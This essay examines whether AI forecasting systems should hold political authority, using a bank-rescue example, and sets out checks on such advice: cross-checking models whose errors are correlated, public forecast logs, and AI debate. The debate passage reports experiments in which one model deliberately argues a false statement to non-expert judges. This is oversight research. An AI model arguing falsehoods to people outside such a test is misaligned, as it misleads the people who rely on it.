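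Estlund requires a justification for political rule to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A view can be mistaken and still be qualified. Even if the pope communicates directly with God, governments may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can doubt it without being crazy or vicious. But the objections of someone who thinks his race should rule the others carry no weight. So even if experts exist, they may not be acceptable as rulers, because qualified people can disagree about who the experts are.

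Fairness alone does not explain why elections have authority, because tossing a coin is also fair. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance, in a way that all qualified people can accept. He compares it to a jury. A jailer who privately thinks a verdict was wrong still must not free the prisoner, but he would have no reason to respect juries if they decided at random. Similarly, if parliament properly debated and passed a law against rescuing banks, the minister would have to obey it even if the system correctly predicted that the law would cost more than it saved.

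Estlund requires that political authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view, but he deliberately leaves open who counts as qualified. Someone can reasonably doubt a forecasting system if its supplier owns bank shares or if its record covers other kinds of question. It would be harder to doubt a system that had publicly forecast bank failures better than everyone else for twenty years. If people who still rejected that system no longer counted as qualified, the requirement would not stop it from ruling on that question. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the requirement does not block every form of rule by those who know more.

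Another part of Estlund's theory may even favour the experts. He proposes that an arrangement has authority over people if it would be wrong for them to refuse consent to it, just as if they had consented. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this would oblige people to accept the procedures that solve moral problems best, which may not be democratic. It concedes that qualified people might then reject those procedures, so the dispute again depends on who counts as qualified.

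Lippert-Rasmussen gives a simpler reason to doubt that greater expertise always warrants greater authority. The available options may depend on who decides, so non-experts' second-best option could be better than the best one open to experts. For example, if depositors would trust a minister's promise to protect their savings but not a machine's, the minister might be able to stop a bank run that the machine could predict but not prevent.

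A parliament can delegate decisions to experts. Many countries let central banks set interest rates, and their parliaments can change the law if they dislike the results. The bankers' expertise is a good reason to delegate to them, but their right to decide comes from the law.

### Brennan's case against incompetent voters

The Georgetown University philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule, and bases his defence of epistocracy on voters' incompetence. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes an article in which he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy would be at least less unjust than universal suffrage. Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignore the evidence and convict someone on a whim, the defendant has a strong complaint, even though no particular expert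 had a right to replace them. Voters also impose their decisions on other people, so Brennan thinks those people are entitled to competent decisions.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) considers several ways to give knowledge more weight. Voters might have to pass an exam, or better-informed voters might get extra votes. A government could also let everyone vote, record each voter's background and score on a test of basic facts, and use statistics to estimate what the public would have chosen if everyone had scored perfectly. An AI system could easily run such a scheme, but whoever wrote the test and built the statistical model would strongly influence the result.

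Political quizzes may also be a poor measure of competence. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that parents do badly when pollsters ask them about important matters in raising healthy, educated children, yet may still make good decisions. Richer people also tend to do better on political quizzes than poorer people, so a voter exam could leave the electorate better informed about economics but worse informed about what a bank failure does to a poor town.

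Even if Brennan is right about voters, his argument does not give the forecasting system a right to decide. It might show that a minister who cannot understand a bank should not decide alone what happens to it. But disqualifying one decision-maker does not authorize a better-informed one, just as dismissing a bad jury does not entitle the best-informed person in the public gallery to decide the verdict.

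### What many people know together

The political theorist Hélène Landemore disputes the assumption that a small group of experts would decide better. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and diverse group can be wiser than its cleverest members, partly because discussion brings out what individual members missed and partly because voting can cancel out their errors.

If nine officials are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 90% of the time, as often as the system. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, now called the jury theorem, in the eighteenth century. But Estlund sees "fatal obstacles" to applying it to democracy. When voters are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. Shared errors also don't cancel out, so nine officials who ask the same chatbot may be no more accurate than one.

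Landemore's case for discussion draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Under certain conditions, a random group of diverse problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem is mathematically trivial and does not support such broad claims. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, but people who argue about bank rescues often disagree about that.

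Landemore's case is more convincing when different people know different facts. A depositor may have noticed the queue at her branch, and a builder may know that the bank has stopped lending to firms like his. The payment records may not show either fact. But an official can collect such facts without holding a vote, and so can an AI system, as the British government's Consult tries to do. The argument therefore supports asking many people more strongly than it supports letting them all decide.

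### Good decisions that nobody can follow

People might object to a machine's decisions even if they were consistently better than any parliament's. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democracy's decisions cannot fully explain its authority. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* describes what might be missing when algorithms make the decisions.

He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part, not one in which computers seize power for their own ends. He separates the worry that such systems collect data secretly from the worry that people cannot understand how they work, and thinks the second has received too little attention. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

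Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a kettle. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plans their route. He thinks citizens would be in a similar position if they knew only that a system picks out likely tax evaders. They don't need to understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors the system uses. Secrecy laws make this difficult, as do systems that learn their own rules and programs built on top of other programs. Keeping a person in charge may not help if that person doesn't understand the system well enough to question it.

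He does not conclude that governments should get rid of these systems. An algorithm can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and careful designers may be able to make it less biased than officials. He thinks people have to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation and understanding.

Much of ordinary government would fail a requirement that citizens fully understand how decisions are made, since few can follow a central bank's economic models. But citizens can argue about a minister's decision without following the model. She can tell them that a bank has an 80% chance of failing, that its failure would cost €10 billion, and that she would rather spend €1 billion to prevent it. A critic can hire another forecaster, dispute the €10 billion, or say that the money should go to hospitals. If the system outputs only the word "rescue", even the minister cannot tell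 what probability, loss estimate or spending priorities it used. Keeping the forecast separate from the recommendation would help much more than a good explanation of how the forecast works.

### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

Christiano's *The Rule of the Many* (1996) bases its theory of democracy on a similar separation. Citizens choose the aims of society, and politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Voters would decide how much safe savings matter to them compared with low taxes, without needing to understand capital rules. Christiano recognises that citizens need some assurance that experts are pursuing the chosen aims. He relies partly on people whose knowledge overlaps with the experts', such as politicians who know enough economics to question economists.

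The economist Robin Hanson would replace the experts with a betting market. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), he calls this system futarchy. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. Traders then bet on how each proposal would affect that measure, and a proposal becomes law if market prices clearly show that traders expect it to raise welfare.

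For the troubled bank, one set of bets would pay out according to later welfare if the state rescues it, and the market would refund them otherwise. A second set would pay out in the same way if the state refuses, and the market would refund those if it goes ahead with the rescue. If welfare is scored from 0 to 100 and the prices imply 62 with a rescue and 58 without, the state rescues the bank. The market always refunds the bets on the rejected policy, so nobody learns whether traders were right about it.

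Like forecasts based on past rescues, the prices may give a wrong idea of a rescue's effects, because traders may take a rescue as a sign that officials know the bank is in terrible condition. The bank's owners might also buy bets to push up the price for a rescue. Hanson argues that attempts at manipulation attract better-informed traders, who profit by correcting the price. That may happen in a busy market with months to spare, but in a thin market over one weekend, owners with a billion euros at stake could probably outspend those traders.

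### The value judgement in the measure

Both proposals need someone to specify the aims precisely enough to compare policies. Suppose every expert and every trader agrees on these forecasts for the bank:

| | Rescue | Let it fail |
|---|---|---|
| National income lost within five years | €1 billion | €3 billion |
| Chance of another banking crisis in the following fifteen years | 40% | 10% |

A rescue makes a later crisis more likely because other banks will expect the same help and take more risks. Suppose everyone also agrees that a later crisis would cost €10 billion. If voters count later losses in full, a rescue costs €5 billion on average and letting the bank fail costs €4 billion, so the state should refuse. If they count later losses at half, because they fall on future taxpayers who may be richer, a rescue costs €3 billion and a failure €3.5 billion, so the state should step in.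 Refusing becomes the better choice once later losses count for more than two-thirds as much as present ones.

No forecast can determine that fraction, and voters probably haven't given one. They may have said that they want safe savings and no rewards for reckless bankers, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. Under Christiano's division of labour, an expert who chooses the fraction is choosing part of the aim while appearing to choose only the means. A minister could ask the public or parliament to choose it, but they may not realise there is a choice until an expert shows them the two rows of the table.

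The means used to reach a goal can also matter in themselves. The cheapest way to save the bank might be to lie to its depositors until Monday. Someone who had voted to keep savings safe could still object to the lie, and a measure of national income would not reflect her objection.

Hanson's representatives have to write down their measure beforehand, so people can at least argue about it. But each feature of the measure will favour some policies over others. If it adds up national income, it counts a euro lost by a pensioner the same as one lost by a bank's shareholder. If it stops after five years, it gives the later crisis no weight, and market prices will favour the rescue. An official who chose five years only because the statistics were easier to collect would have decided the case without making a forecast.

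## Ways to keep advice open to challenge

A right of appeal or explanation is of little use to people who have no grounds for thinking the advice is wrong. When the minister reads the 80% figure on Saturday, she is allowed to overrule it, but she needs a way to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Several checks could help by interrupting different steps through which good advice becomes control. Most of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks and online experiments, not from ministries.

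### A second system

The simplest check is to ask a second system the same question. If the two disagree, the person asking cannot accept both answers and has to look into the matter rather than defer.

Suppose each system is wrong on a share *p* of yes-or-no questions, and their errors have correlation ρ. Both are then wrong on a share

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and the errors are independent, this is 1%. If the correlation is 0.6, it is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%.

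| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 864 |
| They disagree | 180 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 64 |

The first system makes 100 errors in these 1,000 questions. A second system exposes 90 of them if its errors are independent of the first's, but only 36 if they are correlated. In both cases, half of the disagreements are false alarms, which are the main drawback of this check apart from the expense of a second contract. The check fails when both systems give the same wrong answer. This happens in 1.2% of the cases where they agree if their errors are independent, and in 6.9% if they are correlated, which is not much better than the 10% she faced with one system.

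Adding more systems helps less when they are correlated. By a common approximation, *n* systems with correlation ρ provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.6, ten systems are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to less than 1.7.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them with different designs.

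Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one test. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. This made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single model. On a second test, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

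These were judging tasks. Spiro (2026) tested forecasting in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, giving 568 Metaculus questions to three older models, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters answered roughly 50% to every question, both would be off by about half in the same direction each time, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly even if they had reached their answers in unrelated ways.

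Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a broader objection. Students who take the same exam tend to miss the same hard questions without copying. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. But researchers have to infer difficulty from which questions the models miss, so a blind spot shared by all the models will look like a hard question.

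A mistake that both systems make does the same harm whatever its cause, but the minister needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A second system that differs more from the first might help if the two share a flaw, but it will not help much if some banks are simply hard to forecast.

Language models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how similarly 38 models put their text together, then counted shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the pairs that wrote most alike. The overall association was modest, so a ministry with enough past forecasts from two suppliers would do better to compare their errors directly.

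On questions of value, consulting a panel of models may add almost nothing to consulting one. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that sixteen models, given fifteen cases with no uniquely correct answer, produced as much variety as 1.69 independent voices, compared with 1.43 for one model asked repeatedly. If the minister asked such a panel whether a rescue was fair, she could easily mistake the models' agreement for a consensus among reasonable people.

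Panels of models do better at some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested ways to pick the best of several attempted solutions to a problem. On all seven benchmarks, agreement across different models was a better guide than a single model's verdict. A second system can therefore be worth having despite the shared errors, but its agreement should reassure the minister much less than an independent second opinion would.

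### Forecasts on the record

A public record of forecasts can inform the decision to trust a system in the first place. Before each decision, the supplier would deposit its forecast with someone outside the ministry. It would specify the question, the date, the excluded cases, and what would count against the forecast before the outcome is known. For example, the supplier might state that a forecast of 80% is too high if large depositors have not started withdrawing their money by Friday. Officials would also have to record the answers they discarded.

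Forecasts used to test a system must be made before the events they predict. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about prediction-market questions that had already been settled. On the initial 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score (a measure of error) 35.8% worse than that of the large commercial models. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the gap was only 8.9%. The large models had apparently learned some of the earlier outcomes in training. On the later questions, the average forecast of all 15 models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. These models could not search the internet, so the result is weak evidence about the best forecasting systems. But if a supplier demonstrates its product on old bank failures, the model may already have learned the outcomes in training.

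A short record of forecasts is weak evidence of a system's accuracy. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance of failure to banks that actually fail 60% of the time, and the ministry will reject it if 12 or fewer of 20 such banks fail. This test would wrongly reject a calibrated system about 3% of the time, but would catch the bad one only 58% of the time. If the ministry instead rejected the system when 34 or fewer of 50 banks failed, it would catch the bad one 90% of the time, with about the same risk of rejecting a calibrated one. But few ministers will see 50 banks in such trouble. The ministry could also ask for forecasts of events that happen every week, such as withdrawals at each bank, although a system that predicts withdrawals well may still be bad at predicting failures.

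Some parts of the advice can't be tested against events, such as estimates for the option the minister rejected or the weight the system gives to future taxpayers. The log should mark these parts as unscored. Otherwise, a good record of predicting withdrawals could make them look more reliable than they are.

Keeping a log costs little, but it can cause problems. An alarming forecast could start a run if it were published immediately, so some entries would have to stay sealed until the danger had passed. Officials might also ask fewer awkward questions if they knew the answers would be published. The record will mislead people if the supplier can fill it with easy questions, so the ministry or an outside body should choose them.

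### Staff who answer first

A ministry can protect its ability to check a system's advice by having an examiner write down her own estimate before she sees the system's. This keeps her estimate independent. Over several years, the ministry could also use these estimates to see whether its staff were getting worse at the work.

It is less clear that answering first would preserve their skill. Practice on some cases may not be enough, since the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study also still treated some patients without AI. Committing to an answer also doesn't guarantee that people will use advice well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. One AI adviser then argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one.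 People were right 51.3% of the time before the advice and 48.8% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. Because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot show whether people would have relied on the adviser even more if they hadn't.

A ministry could itself test whether examiners catch more errors when they give their own answer before seeing the system's forecast. It could give examiners old bank files with forecasts that include known errors, have a random half answer before seeing the forecasts, and count how many errors each group catches. To learn whether answering first also affects examiners' skill, it would have to keep each group on its own procedure for a year or more and then test everyone without the system.

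Regular trials without the system would show whether the ministry could still cope if the supplier failed or raised its price. The ministry could make more mistakes if it acted on the staff's answers during a trial. If the system is right 90% of the time and the staff 70%, it would make 20 more in every hundred cases. It could avoid most of these by opening the system's sealed forecast before the final decision. But staff who expect that forecast to decide the case have less reason to try, so their pay or promotion might have to depend partly on how accurate their own sealed answers are.

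The larger cost is employing people whom the system seems to have made unnecessary. After the system has done well for several years, a finance ministry looking for savings may find an examiner's salary hard to defend. Legislatures do sometimes pay this kind of cost to avoid relying on somebody else's experts. The US Congress set up its own Congressional Budget Office in the 1970s, partly so that it would not have to depend on the president's budget office.

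### Two models on opposite sides

Two copies of the same model will usually make the same mistake. If the minister tells them to defend opposite answers, at least one has to look for reasons against the mistaken answer. This could help when she can no longer check a forecast herself but can still follow an argument about it.

Carro and colleagues tested this with ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were not experts, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards.

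Taking a majority vote among the judges raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges brought no further gain. A minister using this method could therefore collect her officials' verdicts separately, much as Sennacherib is supposed to have separated his diviners.

A single judge who is right 57.6% of the time still does only slightly better than chance. The judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy, since those who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Carro and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not help consistently otherwise. The minister's case partly resembles the experiments in which debate helped, because the systems can search payment records that she has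 no time to read.

Letting a weaker model judge the debate to save her time would be risky. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this may have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A debate like this takes a few minutes to read. It can fail if neither side has a crucial fact, such as a secret offer to buy the bank. It can also make a settled question look open, because the false side gets as many words as the true one. If the two models debate whether to rescue the bank rather than whether it will fail, both may have the facts right and differ only over what matters more. A judge can't settle that disagreement by working out which side is lying.

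### Tools for people outside government

The checks so far help the minister, but shareholders, journalists and opposition politicians also need grounds to object. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes three tools that anyone could use. The first would work like a search engine, but return forecasts as good as a superforecaster's. The second would work out the likely consequences of different actions. The third would analyse public sources to show when someone in power was acting out of self-interest. With these tools, a journalist could question the minister's forecast on Sunday instead of waiting for an inquiry.

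Forethought offers these as design sketches to encourage people to build them, so there are no results to judge yet. A reader with experience of scenario planning replied that the exercise is often more valuable than the document it produces, because it makes the relevant people think about the future. If a machine did the exercise for them, decision-makers might lose the skill and consider only the options the machine listed. This is one practitioner's opinion, but these would be real drawbacks of making such advice effortless.

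Wide access will not be much of a check if everyone uses the same system. Journalists would then repeat the minister's mistakes, and trust in that system could last long after a better one appeared. People deciding whether to switch might well ask the system they already trusted. The system could also look accurate partly because depositors trusted its forecasts and acted on them.

Testers would struggle to show that a rival system is slightly more accurate than the established one. Suppose the established system is right 90% of the time, the rival 92%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Testers would need about 1,300 questions with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. People would find it easier to agree on public comparisons early, before they have a favourite system and know which of their beliefs the other systems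 would contradict.

Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters were already absorbing language models' errors. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers language models later gave. But the forecasts' general movement towards the truth could explain this. The study would probably have missed a small effect, and Metaculus forecasters are harder to sway than most people.

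Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a single system that combines many models can do at least as well as the separate models, and often better. This resolves the worry about lost information, but whoever runs the combined system still chooses which models to include and how much weight to give each one. The minister would also see only one figure, whereas two separate systems might have given her conflicting ones. The operator could at least publish each model's forecast beside the combined one.

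### Good advice that checks throw away

A check can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. A ministry that followed the majority vote instead of the best model would have had about 19 fewer correct answers. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a common mistake could easily outvote the best model. In *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), the best of seven models scored 95.3% and the vote scored 88.6%.

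A simple vote works poorly partly because it counts a poor adviser as much as a good one. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model by its record on other questions, the panel reached 96.2%, slightly better than the best model. Douven also trained a weighting on earlier questions, which improved the combined Brier score on later ones from 0.313 to 0.241. This weighting tended to favor models whose errors differed from the others' over models that were accurate on their own. A ministry with a good log could do the same, or it could skip the vote and treat disagreement as a reason to investigate.

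To measure what a check loses, the ministry has to record the system's advice before the check and the decision after it. Suppose a check changes the advice in 20 cases, correcting eight errors and overturning 12 right answers. Judged by the number of cases, it does more harm than good. But suppose each error would have left a failing bank without help, costing €10 billion when a rescue costs €1 billion, and each overturned answer led to an unnecessary rescue. The eight corrections would have saved €9 billion each, or €72 billion in total, and the 12 unnecessary rescues would have wasted €12 billion.

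When the ministry rescues a bank, it often cannot tell which answer was right. It could learn more from smaller decisions, such as which banks to inspect. If it skipped the check for a random tenth of these decisions, it could compare their results and delays with those of the rest.

Even this could undervalue a check meant to catch rare disasters, since in most years it would find nothing. The ministry could run drills by planting serious errors among sound forecasts, then counting how many errors its staff catch and how many sound forecasts they reject.
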